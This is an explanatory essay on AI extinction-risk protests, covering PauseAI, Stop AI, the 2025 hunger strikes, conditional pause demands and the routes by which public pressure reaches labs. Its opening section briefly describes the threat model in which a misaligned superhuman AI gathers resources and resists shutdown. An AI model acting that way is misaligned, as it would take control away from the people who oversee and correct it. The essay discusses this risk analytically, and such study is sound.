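# Do public demonstrations about AI extinction risk change minds at AI labs, or mainly public opinion?

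## What demonstrations are meant, and whom do they address?

Public demonstrations about AI extinction risk are visible, collective acts by people who fear that advanced artificial intelligence could end or permanently disempower humanity. They include marches, rallies, blockades, hunger strikes, boycotts and open letters. The first to attract wide attention was an open letter in March 2023, and street protests followed that May. Most demonstrations target AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

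Organisers see two ways a demonstration could slow AI companies down. The direct route is to persuade, shame or embolden people inside the labs. The public route is to make voters care, so that their concern puts pressure on the labs through law, markets or reputation. These aims can conflict, since a chant that mocks a chief executive may attract news coverage but annoy the lab's staff.

### Why people fear extinction

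Engineers train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing it line by line. *What is AI Extinction Risk?*, by the campaign group ControlAI, compares the result to an organism that people grow, and argues that nobody has a reliable way to set its goals precisely. If such a system came to outperform people at nearly everything, and its goals differed from the ones its developers intended, it would have reason to gather resources and resist shutdown, and people might be unable to stop it. Specialists call the task of giving AI systems the intended goals "alignment", and many consider it unsolved. One insider in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) put the risk above 10% within the next decade and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI far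 beyond human ability.

Lab leaders Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a public statement in 2023 that named extinction as a risk. Sceptics, including the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and staff of Human Rights Watch, reply that such speculation draws attention away from harm AI already causes. Some add that talk of all-powerful machines flatters the companies that sell AI.

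### The groups and their demands

According to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), the people most worried about AI spent years advising labs and think tanks and were cautious about campaigning, partly because they wanted to be taken seriously. Two American nonprofits are close to this insider tradition. The Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark and the programmer Jaan Tallinn helped to found, published the 2023 letter that asked labs to pause. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, which Dan Hendrycks runs, published the extinction statement. It called for reducing the risk to be a priority but did not ask for a pause.

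PauseAI, which the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in Utrecht in May 2023, holds street protests over the same concern. Its *Theory of Change* calls for a worldwide halt to the development of the most capable models "until we know how to do it safely and under democratic control". The group expects no company or country to stop alone, because whoever builds a powerful system first stands to gain money or power. It therefore wants a treaty, and points to the bans on blinding laser weapons and ozone-damaging CFCs. Protesters who sign its *Protesters Code of Conduct* promise to remain nonviolent and obey all applicable laws. PauseAI US, a separate organisation, seeks the same kind of pause and also keeps to lawful protest.

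Stop AI, an activist group founded in 2024 and based in Oakland, California, goes further on both counts. In its written proposal, the group demands that governments permanently ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI smarter than any person across all domains, and destroy existing general-purpose models. Its provisional threshold would outlaw any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, roughly its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023. The group accepts peaceful lawbreaking, such as barricading office entrances, but rejects violence. Before one sit-in at OpenAI, it announced that at least six members would risk arrest, and police arrested three, according to KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*.

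Stop the AI Race is the newest of these groups and has the narrowest demand. Its leader, Michaël Trazzi, is a former AI researcher who held a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2025. According to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026), the group asks the chief executive of each major lab to commit publicly to pausing the development of more capable models "if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same". An executive could make this conditional commitment in a single public statement, whereas PauseAI's demand needs governments to agree and Stop AI's would close the companies' main business. The group's actions in 2026 were marches and rallies, not blockades.

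### From the 2023 letters to the 2026 marches

The pause letter came out a week after GPT-4. Its signatories called on all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of anything more powerful than that model. They cited propaganda, the automation of jobs, human obsolescence and a loss of control over civilisation. They also asked governments for regulation, independent audits before training and public money for safety research. More than 30,000 people signed, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk.

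On 30 May 2023, hundreds of experts and public figures signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, then at the University of Cambridge, had suggested a single sentence instead of a letter because more people could agree to it. The signatories included more than 100 professors of AI and the three lab leaders. But its brevity also meant that the statement committed nobody to any policy, so a chief executive could sign it and continue training models.

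Street protests began with a small PauseAI gathering outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels in May 2023. A year later, the group held protests in thirteen countries ahead of an international AI summit in Seoul. Crowds reached the hundreds in 2026. PauseAI UK reports that around 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI and other technology companies that February. It organised the march with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with AI's existing harms, which supplied half the marchers. In March, by Trazzi's own count, nearly 200 people walked between the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and Musk's company xAI.

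Reports of the next San Francisco march, on 11 July 2026, disagree about its size. Financial Express put it at about 400 without naming a source. The San Francisco Chronicle counted over 200, a figure Hindustan Times repeated in *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*. Hunter (2026), who photographed the march for a local news site, wrote only of "hundreds" in *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco*. The Chronicle's number is the best sourced and fits Hunter's account, so "over 200" is the safer figure.

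Later protests in the city were smaller. Trazzi's group marched again on 17 September, the last day of Dreamforce, a large technology conference. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen protesters that morning, while Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* reported "dozens" for the whole march. About two dozen people also stood outside OpenAI on 20 October, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). That rally was one of many held that day across 50 American cities and college campuses, organised by Irreplaceable, a nonprofit launched in August by climate activists, civil rights leaders and trade unions. The protesters' complaints went beyond extinction, and one sign read "Water For People, Not Data Centers".

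Protesters gathered in New York and San Francisco on 19 November 2026, Anthropic's first day on the stock market. UA.News' *US protests target Anthropic after record IPO* summarises a Guardian report of about 30 people in New York and about three dozen outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters by eleven in the morning. The AFP news agency reported around a hundred in San Francisco in Digital Journal's *'We don’t want to die'* (2026). The two San Francisco figures can both be right, since The Guardian's covers only the morning. *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* (Katsuyama, 2026) describes two separate rallies there, one with former lab researchers and the other a Stop AI blockade of the doors.

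By the highest estimates, none of the 2026 marches drew more than about 400 people. The pause letter had about 75 times that many signatures, though signing a letter takes far less effort than attending a march.

### Who is speaking, and to whom

Demonstrators differ in how close they are to the labs. Most marchers are activists with no professional tie to the field. Experts such as Bengio have scientific standing but don't work at the companies they criticise. Lab employees can back a demand by withholding their work, which a company needs to build its next model. These groups can overlap. Aleesa Carbo, a student and one of the July marchers, belonged to a research fellowship whose graduates often take jobs at labs such as Anthropic.

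The protests address lab staff and executives, lawmakers, and the general public, but a protest's location doesn't reliably show which audience it is meant for. Irreplaceable's activists stood outside OpenAI to make demands of Congress. Stop AI sits down in front of lab doors, yet its stated aim is to raise awareness "among the general public". The September marchers tried to reach all three audiences in one day. They told the companies to pause, urged employees of OpenAI and Anthropic to leave their jobs and push for international limits, and then walked to City Hall to ask the mayor to declare a local AI state of emergency.

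Participants often hope to influence one audience through another. Carbo told the Chronicle that demonstrations alone may not be enough, but that people who hear about them might contact their representatives. *You should come to the AI protest*, an appeal on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues instead that outside pressure would win resources for people inside the labs who already want to coordinate a slowdown. On that argument, protests would strengthen these employees' position without having to change anyone's mind at the labs.

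An open letter by lab employees is hard to place in this scheme. In July 2026, staff at the leading companies published "Pacing the Frontier", which urges Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports 1,134 signers, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports more than 1,200. The letter is a demonstration addressed to lawmakers, but it is also one of the few direct measures of elite opinion, meaning the views of the labs' researchers, other staff and executives. Counting it both as a protest that moved the labs and as proof that they have moved would treat the same event as cause and effect.

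A list of signatures does not show why people signed or what they thought a year earlier. Fortune (2026) linked the alarm at the labs that month to an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which OpenAI traced to its own internal testing. Marchers had been outside OpenAI's office in the same month, so timing alone cannot separate the two influences. Chief executives also signed, which makes the list harder to interpret. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote, "They could just stop," and other critics suspected established firms of protecting their market position.

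### What a protest could change

Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, regardless of which side they take. A voter may tell a pollster that she wants strict rules for AI and then choose her candidate based on food prices. Her opinion favours the protesters, but AI has low salience for her, so a politician can safely ignore that opinion. A demonstration could raise the salience of AI without changing anyone's position.

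The Overton window is the range of policies that people can advocate in public without being dismissed as extreme. A politician who proposed banning smoking in bars in the 1960s would have seemed extreme, but by the 2000s legislatures were passing such bans. Protesters who demand a permanent ban on AGI may hope to make a treaty or a temporary pause seem moderate by comparison.

Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it. In an office, for example, each employee might privately think a project will fail but believe that the others are confident. When one of them voices this doubt in a full meeting, nobody learns anything about the project, but each now knows that colleagues share the doubt, and objecting becomes easier. The Center for AI Safety had a similar problem in mind when it published its 2023 statement. In the accompanying text, it described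 how hard people found it to speak up about the most severe risks. A public list of respected names makes speaking up easier.

Any of these shifts can happen without changing what the labs do, so it helps to distinguish private belief (what a researcher or executive thinks), public stance (what they will say or sign) and company conduct (what the lab trains, releases and spends money on). The pause letter called for a change in conduct and failed to get it. No lab paused, and a year later the Future of Life Institute itself noted the vast sums that companies were putting into larger systems. The extinction statement recorded a public stance but did not change conduct. Stop the AI Race also asks for a stance, because a conditional promise doesn't require a lab to do anything until its rivals make the same promise. The group's website cites Hassabis, who answered "I think so" when a Bloomberg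 journalist raised a collective pause with him in January 2026. That was two months before the group's March protest, so the march cannot have prompted it, and an interview answer falls well short of a company commitment.

What a lab does can also change without a change in what its staff believe, and the reverse. A law may force a lab to slow down while its executives still think the danger is exaggerated. A researcher frightened by a protest may say nothing and go back to work.

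## How might a protest change minds inside an AI lab?

A protest can try to influence lab leaders directly. They already acknowledged the danger when they signed the 2023 extinction statement, so protesters aim to make them act on it, or at least promise to act if their rivals do. *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, written by a speaker at the March 2026 march, describes a crowd that wanted chief executives to say that AI is moving too fast, that they want to stop, and that they will stop if governments can solve the coordination problem.

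Protesters also hope to reach the staff. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* points out that many people who worry about AI take jobs at the labs to do safety research. Protesters may therefore have sympathisers inside. Trazzi told the magazine that he had found a brief PauseAI protest frustrating. He thinks activists put pressure on a company "by coming every day, by actually being annoying".

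### The hunger strikes of September 2025

On 1 September 2025, Guido Reichstadter, a 45-year-old member of Stop AI, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office. He took only water, vitamins and electrolytes, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025). In 2022, he had fasted for 14 days to pressure the mayor of Miami-Dade County to declare a climate emergency.

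Reichstadter wanted Anthropic to stop developing dangerous AI and to use its resources to negotiate an international halt. He also wanted Amodei to explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives. He handed a security guard a letter asking Amodei for a meeting and said he would fast until he got one. He appealed to employees too. On a video call with a fellow striker, he retold the Bible story in which God agrees to spare Sodom if Abraham can find ten righteous people there. "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic," he said.

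Trazzi began his own strike outside Google DeepMind's London office on 5 September in support of Reichstadter, but he asked for much less than Reichstadter had. His open letter called on Hassabis to state publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models (the most capable ones) if all the other major companies in the West and China did the same. Denys Sheremet, who had dropped out of a master's degree in AI, travelled from Amsterdam to join him.

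Waite (2025), in *Meet the protesters staging a hunger strike to prevent AI ‘catastrophe’*, writes that Sheremet joined on the third day, whereas The Standard reports that the two men started together. Trazzi announced on 11 September that he had fainted and was stopping on the advice of two doctors, so his strike lasted six or seven days. Futurism reports that Reichstadter's lasted 30 days.

Two weeks into Reichstadter's fast, Anthropic had not responded publicly. In London, Trazzi wrote that a close colleague of Hassabis had passed on the letter and that "we can assume he's now read it". Waite reported that several researchers from DeepMind and the nearby Meta offices had stopped to talk, though many more walked past with their eyes on the floor. Trazzi said employees of Google, DeepMind, Meta and Sony were among those who had offered support.

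Organisers credit the strike with Hassabis's favourable answer in January 2026 about a collective pause. SFist (2026) quotes them as saying that such a pause was "the main ask" in London, and the event page by Stop The AI Race (2026) says, "Public pressure works." The timing makes it possible that the strike influenced him, but he had acknowledged the risk of extinction more than two years before it, and the group offers no evidence that he would have answered differently in August 2025.

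### Moral appeal and conversation

A moral appeal to a lab leader depends on a gap between his words and his actions. The protester points to the leader's own warnings and asks why the company continues, leaving him to change course or justify himself. Sheremet made this argument about Hassabis: "if you say something like that, your actions match." A hunger strike makes the protester's sincerity harder to doubt because it involves physical suffering. Trazzi thought Amodei was especially vulnerable to this kind of appeal because he had claimed to do more than any other lab chief to warn the public, so mistreating a hunger striker would make him look inconsistent.

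Anthropic, however, argues in its safety policy, quoted by PC Gamer, that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An executive who believes this can regard his work as the responsible choice, so an accusation of hypocrisy won't trouble him much. To change his mind, a protester also has to address what competitors would do if his company paused.

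Mikhail Samin, a critic of the strikes, argued that a hunger strike works when the target must either give in or look like a villain, and that AI companies would not realistically give in to a few outsiders. Trazzi replied that this applied mostly to Reichstadter's demands, whereas he himself had not called Hassabis a villain and had asked for a statement that DeepMind could actually make.

Conversation can reach people who would ignore an open letter. An employee who passes the same protester every morning may eventually stop, hear his reasons and repeat them to colleagues. Trazzi expected more of this at Anthropic than at OpenAI because more of Anthropic's employees cared about safety. He believed that the two main pressures on Anthropic over SB 1047, a 2024 California AI safety bill, had come from safety-minded staff and from Amazon, a major investor. He reasoned that if security guards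 had removed Reichstadter, Anthropic's staff would have argued about it.

Events in London fit the first step of this account. One part-time researcher came outside during Waite's interview because, he said, "I think this discussion is important." But people who stop to talk are probably more sympathetic than those who hurry past, and Waite's report does not show that anyone changed their mind.

### Making staff harder to hire and keep

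Protests could also affect a lab without changing anyone's view of extinction. Suppose a graduate has offers from an AI lab and a medical software company. If her friends would be ashamed of her for joining the lab, she may turn it down or ask for more money. Employees may leave for the same reason. The lab then has to raise pay or do its work with fewer skilled people.

How much researchers can slow a lab by stopping work depends on how easily it can replace them. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, from May 2026, proposes a coordinated work stoppage. In the comments, its author wrote that labs were generally thought to still need their researchers, but that the period in which a walkout would matter might be ending. A commenter suggested that progress might depend more on model size and training data quality than on the researchers.

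If a worried researcher resigns and someone unworried takes her job, the lab loses time and money, but its staff also become less receptive to the next protest.

### When each doubter thinks the others are content

Unless their doubts are common knowledge, employees who agree with the protesters may wait for colleagues to speak first. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model that shows how strongly this waiting can affect what a group does. Each person in the model has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person joins in.

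In a hypothetical lab, all 100 employees privately want the lab to slow down, but each has a threshold, the number of colleagues who must speak out before they will. One employee has a threshold of 0 and will speak out alone. Another has a threshold of 1, another of 2, and so on up to 99. Once the first employee speaks, the person with a threshold of 1 joins. That makes two, so the person with a threshold of 2 joins, and the process continues until all 100 have spoken.

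If the employee with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, and everyone else stayed the same, the first employee would speak but nobody would be willing to be the second. The other 99 would remain silent, although the average threshold would have risen only from 49.50 to 49.51. A visitor would find an open revolt in one lab and a lone dissenter in the other, even though the two workforces hold the same opinions.

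A protest could lead employees at the silent lab to speak up. If one of the two employees with a threshold of 2 meets a friend at a march and decides to speak anyway, there are then two speakers. That is enough for the other employee with a threshold of 2, and the rest follow one at a time. A protest could equally silence the first lab. If the employee with a threshold of 1 finds the chants embarrassing and decides to wait until two colleagues have spoken instead of one, nobody follows the first speaker.

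The model assumes that everyone can see who has spoken and gives each colleague equal weight. In a real company, hearing from one respected team leader may matter more than hearing from twenty strangers. An outside protester may not count towards anyone's threshold, since he risks nothing at work. The protest has to get employees to speak up, or at least give them a chance to find each other.

The May 2026 proposal is designed so that no researcher has to go first. Researchers would promise to stop advancing AI capabilities for a set number of months if at least a set number of colleagues at every major lab promised the same. A website would show how many had signed at each lab, with the labs' names hidden, and would reveal the signatories only once the condition was met. The author acknowledges that signatories could lose their jobs, and that those on H-1B work visas would then have 60 days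 to find another sponsor. The author also had no way to check that a signatory worked at a lab without some risk of the employer finding out.

### The appeal to lab employees to march

Before the July 2026 march, an appeal on discussion forums asked lab employees to show their support in person. It argued that they could send a signal nobody else could. Unlike a nurse or an artist who asks a lab to slow down, employees can say they understand the technology because they build it.

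The appeal then addressed employees' possible reasons for staying away. For those reluctant to protest against their employer, it argued that the company had already hinted at support for a conditional pause, so marching would support a shared goal. It acknowledged that photographs could cause trouble at work. California law gives employees some protection for political activity, although other terms of employment might weaken it. The appeal advised employees to bring colleagues and agree to go only if enough of them came, because if ten turned up, attention would fall on the group instead of on any one person.

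Friends can solve this version of Granovetter's problem between themselves. This also fits the March speaker's observation in *Reflections* that, despite all the flyers, almost everyone at that march seemed to know someone else who was going. An invitation from a colleague may therefore achieve more than a speech by a stranger.

According to the appeal, some marchers would shout "Quit Your Job", and moderate people who stayed at home would leave the shouting to others. Staying away could still be sensible for some employees. A researcher whom senior managers trust may lose that trust if they start to see her as a troublemaker, and she may have more influence in a meeting than in a crowd. The crowd counts for July do not show how many lab employees came.

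### Why ask for a conditional pause?

Trazzi told Waite he had looked for a demand that would improve the world but was also "something [Hassabis] might actually do, or agree to". A conditional pause addresses Anthropic's argument about careless competitors, because a lab would stop only if its competitors did too. Stop The AI Race also wants independent auditors to check that everyone complies. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, the novelist Sloan (2026) wrote that he would not have joined a march against AI in general, but came because this demand was clear and a company could conceivably meet it.

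Whether such a promise would hold depends on what each lab would gain by breaking it. In the example below, two labs, A and B, must each decide whether to pause or race. The numbers rate each outcome for each lab from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). In the first case, a lab does best by racing while its rival pauses, perhaps because it captures the market.

| Racing alone is best | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
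| **A pauses** | A: 3, B: 3 | A: 1, B: 4 |
| **A races** | A: 4, B: 1 | A: 2, B: 2 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by pausing. A therefore races whatever B does, and so does B. Both end up with 2, when they would have had 3 if both had paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a term Axios applies to the AI labs. Exchanging conditional promises doesn't solve it, because once B has paused, A still gains a point by breaking its promise.

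In the second case, the labs' leaders think that a lab racing alone might well build something it cannot control, so they prefer a joint pause to winning the race.

| A joint pause is best | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A: 4, B: 4 | A: 1, B: 3 |
| **A races** | A: 3, B: 1 | A: 2, B: 2 |

Now if B pauses, A prefers to pause as well, since 4 is better than 3. If B races, A still prefers to race. The situation is stable if both labs pause or if both race, and they may be stuck in the race only because neither trusts the other to stop. Let p be A's estimate of the probability that B will pause. Pausing gives A an average of 4p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 3p. Racing gives it 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Pausing is better when p is above one half. A believable public promise from B could push A's estimate above that level, and neither lab would then have a reason to cheat.

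So a conditional promise can hold without outside help only in the second case. In the first, a legal penalty could help by lowering a lone racer's score from 4 to 2. Auditors could also help by catching a cheating lab early enough for the other lab to resume work and cut short the cheater's advantage.

The tables differ partly in what executives believe. A chief executive who expects to control whatever his company builds will see his situation as the first table shows it. If protesters convinced him that his own system might kill him, he would see it as the second table does, and he would want to keep a promise that had been worthless before. Persuasion and the conditional demand can therefore support each other.

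In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) doubts that coordination is as hard as people assume. She points out that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all describe AI as a huge risk and are among the most powerful and capable people in the world. She asks whether they could really fail to win over the others they needed, including China's leader, if they agreed that they wanted a pause. This is a good question if the second table describes their preferences, but talking to each other won't be enough if they privately prefer to win.

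A pause is also harder to coordinate when more labs are involved. Suppose any one of ten labs could spoil a pause by racing, and one lab thinks each of the other nine is 90% likely to stop. If those decisions are independent, the chance that all nine stop is about 39%, so a lab that needed better than even odds would keep going.

Executives can also sound supportive without promising anything. Sloan quotes the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, as writing that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did so. Trazzi objects that this expectation is not a commitment. The organisers' demand also has gaps. SFist complained that they did not explain what they wanted a pause to accomplish, and a promise that depends on every competitor may never take effect. Such a promise could still be useful to a lawmaker, who would know that the labs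 had accepted a pause in principle and could hold them to it.

### Are lab staff open to persuasion?

*The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, an essay by someone who shares the fear of extinction, draws on public opinion research to argue that persuasion works poorly on people who know a subject well. New information adds little to what they already know, and a failed attempt to persuade them leaves them better prepared to resist the next one. According to the essay, nearly all AI researchers who care about the question have made up their minds, and campaigners should turn to the general public.

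A commenter replied that AI researchers revise their views on these questions all the time, as the systems change. The essay includes no survey of researchers that would settle the matter, but Trazzi has passed on an observation that favours it from Chris Painter, who follows the debate closely. Painter said that many people in technology who had given slow AI progress as their reason for not worrying had come to find very rapid progress more plausible, yet he had not heard of many who cared more about safety research as a result.

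The essay does allow for what it calls framing, which means changing the weight someone gives to facts they already know. It suggests that this works better on experts than on newcomers. A hunger striker who asks a safety researcher why she helps a company in a race she considers dangerous is asking her to give the race more weight, not telling her anything new about AI. An employee who speaks out after discovering that her colleagues agree with her doesn't need to be persuaded.

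Another difficulty is that the people most likely to listen may not work at the labs. Of the two London strikers, Trazzi left AI research after three years, and Sheremet abandoned his degree when he decided that the main problem was companies racing, not an unsolved technical puzzle. Others like them may never have applied to a lab. People still at the labs have had years to find reasons for staying. Some think their own work is harmless, and others think the benefits of advanced AI outweigh the risk.

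But some worried staff remain at the labs. Some people joined because they were worried, and many employees signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July 2026. A protest doesn't have to convince these people that AI is dangerous, but it might change whether they believe that speaking up or refusing certain work would achieve anything. That belief depends heavily on what they expect their colleagues to do, so the threshold mechanism seems more promising here than a moral lecture.

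### Trazzi's turn towards the public

During the London strike, Trazzi focused on getting a statement from one chief executive, which he hoped to have within a couple of weeks. In his later interview with Transformer, he emphasized the public more. He thought people already supported regulation, so the task was less to convince them than to tell them "you have a voice in our democracy" and get them to contact their representatives.

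His call for the September 2026 march went further in this direction. By then Amodei and Altman had both asked for government intervention, and Trazzi complained that Washington had not responded. He still invited lab employees to join, but now wanted the city authorities to enforce a pause. He had been thinking about the public's role all along. On the fourth day of his fast, he told Waite that even people with no skills in AI had the power "to influence elections, regulate companies, vote in a referendum".

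## How might a protest work through the wider public?

Campaigners who appeal to the public mostly think that people already agree with them. Felix De Simone, an organising director at PauseAI US, told Transformer that a pause was already popular with Americans and that "it's our job to tap into that popularity and channel it into action". PauseAI also says that most people want AI to slow down. In its published strategy, it attributes the lack of a pause to the race between companies and countries, and to people underestimating how fast AI is advancing. The evidence that the public already agrees with campaigners comes from opinion polls.

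PauseAI UK, which Joseph Miller leads, sees its task as giving people who are worried about superhuman AI something to do. It does not see convincing more people as its main strength. It assumes that each person needs a certain amount of evidence before worrying, and that advances in AI will supply it. If that is right, protests hardly change what the public believes, and their effect should appear in how many people write to politicians, attend meetings and vote on the issue.

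Other campaigners concentrate on persuasion. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a drive to sponsor social media posts and work with online stars such as Hank Green. The drive included an eight-week fellowship whose members had to devote 60% of their content to AI's impact on society. Online content like this could therefore change public opinion as easily as a march could.

### Holly Elmore's case for outside pressure

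Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, made a detailed case for public advocacy in 2023. She distinguished an "inside game", working within the system one wants to change, from an "outside game", pressuring it from outside. She placed campaign methods on a spectrum between the two, drawing on her earlier work in animal advocacy.

Near the inside end of Elmore's spectrum of animal groups, the Good Food Institute welcomed the meat producer Tyson Foods' investment in a clean meat startup. The Humane League, further out, asks companies for welfare commitments but also holds protests, and it targeted Tyson on social media. At the outside end, members of Direct Action Everywhere break into factory farms at night, remove animals and film the conditions. Elmore argued that these groups help one another, because a company has more reason to make a voluntary promise to a moderate group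 if it would otherwise face a harsher campaign.

She placed people who did safety research at labs or quietly advised governments at the inside end of her AI spectrum, and protesters at the outside end. She thought nearly everyone worked at the inside end because extinction risk had sounded like science fiction until ChatGPT appeared. She also thought inside work could confuse the public, because most people would not expect someone who considered a technology deadly to take a job building it.

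Elmore gave the example of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that was then testing AI models for dangerous abilities and needed the labs' permission. She argued that if the public distrusted the labs enough, the labs might beg for such tests to reassure people. She wanted companies to have to prove their systems safe, instead of critics having to prove them dangerous. She favoured "pause" as a slogan because people could understand it at once, whereas "regulate AI" could mean many conflicting things.

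Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, reached a similar view. In *AI is on the march. Is the AI safety movement ready?*, Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel (2025) argued that social movements could push companies and policymakers to show the caution that the public already wanted. They described the AI safety movement as small, concentrated in richer countries and divided between people worried about present harms and people worried about extinction. They estimated that civic safety groups received less than 0.1% of global AI funding.

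In June 2025, Social Change Lab listed five things a movement needs in Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?*: a shared grievance, an event that brings the danger home, leaders with a compelling story, resources, and a political system open to change. It judged that people were then more infatuated with AI than afraid of it, and that no disaster had yet changed this. Organisers can recruit leaders and raise money, but they cannot control when a triggering event happens. Social Change Lab has an interest in the subject because it has sought funding for research on mobilising people, as in its proposal *How to mobilize people on AI risk*.

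### From a march to the evening news

The public route has five steps. A protest attracts news coverage, which makes AI matter more to people. Some of them contact their representatives. Politicians then pass a law, or the labs' reputations suffer, and the labs change what they do.

For the first step to work, journalists must cover the protest and report what it is about. PauseAI says even small protests get good coverage because the subject is relatively new. The London march of February 2026 supports this, since The Wall Street Journal, The Independent and MIT Technology Review covered it although it drew only about 300 people. But a second or third march of the same size would be less novel, so it may get less coverage. Arrests can also attract reporters, who may then write about the arrests and leave out the protesters' argument.

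The organisers' message can also shift before it reaches a reporter. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that PauseAI's organising director, Irina Tavera, emphasised the danger of autonomous weapons at the London march. One marcher later complained that a PauseAI speaker there had not mentioned extinction. There was a case for talking about weapons, since the same article reports a Social Change Lab finding that they are the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. But a viewer who becomes worried about armed drones may want them banned and have no opinion about a pause.

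Coverage also has to reach people who weren't already following the subject. Some of the marchers themselves may not have been following it closely. Those Transformer's reporter asked had not been following the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which was that week's main AI story.

### Why caring can matter more than agreeing

The second step is about salience, and a hypothetical election shows why it matters. In a district of 100,000 voters, candidate A supports strict AI rules and candidate B opposes them. Most people vote on other issues, but a few vote on AI alone, and they split for and against strict rules in the same proportion as everyone else.

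| | Wide agreement, low salience | Less agreement, higher salience |
|---|---|---|
| Voters who favour strict rules | 70% | 60% |
| Voters who decide on AI alone | 1% (1,000 people) | 8% (8,000 people) |
| Their votes for A | 700 | 4,800 |
| Their votes for B | 300 | 3,200 |
| A's net gain from AI | 400 | 1,600 |

If B leads by 1,000 votes among everyone else, B wins by 600 in the first case. A wins by 600 in the second, even though support for A's position is ten points lower. A protest that annoyed some voters but made many others care could therefore help its cause in an election.

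But if support fell to 45% while 8% still voted on AI, A would lose 800 votes by backing strict rules. The people who care most about AI may also hold different views from everyone else. If many of them owed their jobs to AI companies, B could gain votes on the issue even if most of the district agreed with A.

A poll that measures only support for a pause could therefore miss a protest's main effect. It would show support falling by ten points between the two cases in the table, even though the political reward for supporting strict rules had quadrupled.

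### From concern to a change at the labs

Public concern affects politicians only if they notice it. A volunteer with PauseAI's Australian branch recalls that, at a first meeting, a politician's staff said no constituent had ever raised AI with them. The volunteer found this hard to believe, given how many Australians told pollsters they were worried, but later concluded that worried people hadn't written. When so few people write, one letter can be enough to get a politician's attention. Another volunteer, in Tasmania, sent a letter and was offered a meeting with an MP as a result.

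Miller's group has more experience of this step. It sent a memo to every British MP before a parliamentary debate on AI safety in December 2025, and Miller believes that three MPs used its notes in their speeches. One of them, Iqbal Mohamed, later proposed an amendment that the group had suggested. A film screening in Parliament drew only two MPs, one member of the House of Lords and four or five staff. These results show that direct contact by volunteers can work, but a march helps only if it produces more such volunteers. Miller counted about 20 who did regular work behind the scenes and perhaps 100 who reliably turned up when asked, but he would like 10,000.

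The politicians also need some power over the labs. A British MP cannot order a company in San Francisco to stop training a model. PauseAI notes that treaties often start with a few countries and others then join, but its leaders think a global pause would need a government influential enough to convene the talks. The group also sees the chip supply as a source of leverage. Nvidia designs nearly all the chips that labs use for training, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines from ASML in the Netherlands. PauseAI argues that if any of the three stopped, the whole industry would have to pause. Dutch voters may therefore have some influence over Californian labs through their government's power to regulate ASML.

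A law could slow the labs without ordering a pause. Elmore pointed to American environmental rules that require federal agencies to assess a project's likely effects before it goes ahead. These assessments take 3.4 years on average. A similar duty on AI developers might delay new models considerably, unless they could meet it by filling in a form.

Public pressure can also work through a lab's reputation. In August 2025, PauseAI UK published an open letter in which more than 60 British politicians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. In its report on the letter, TIME established that the company had not given the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release. A couple of months later, the institute got early access to the next major version, Gemini 3 Pro. The letter may have helped, but DeepMind may have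 planned to grant access anyway.

Every step adds a chance of failure. If each of the five had a 50% chance of working, and none affected the others, all five would succeed about 3% of the time. A commenter on PauseAI UK's plans, apparently Trazzi, made a similar calculation for the group's most ambitious scenario, in which an AI disaster shocks the country, a million people march in Westminster and the prime minister agrees to open talks on a global pause. He gave a 50% chance that protests would keep doubling in size every seven months, a 10% chance of a suitable disaster and a 10% chance that the government would respond, for a combined chance of 0.5%.

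Miller replied that the chances were not independent, because a government would be much more likely to respond after a disaster. He put the chance of a disaster at 30% but did not estimate the chance of a response. If that were 50%, the total would be 7.5%, or fifteen times the commenter's estimate. Most of the difference comes from events outside the organisers' control.

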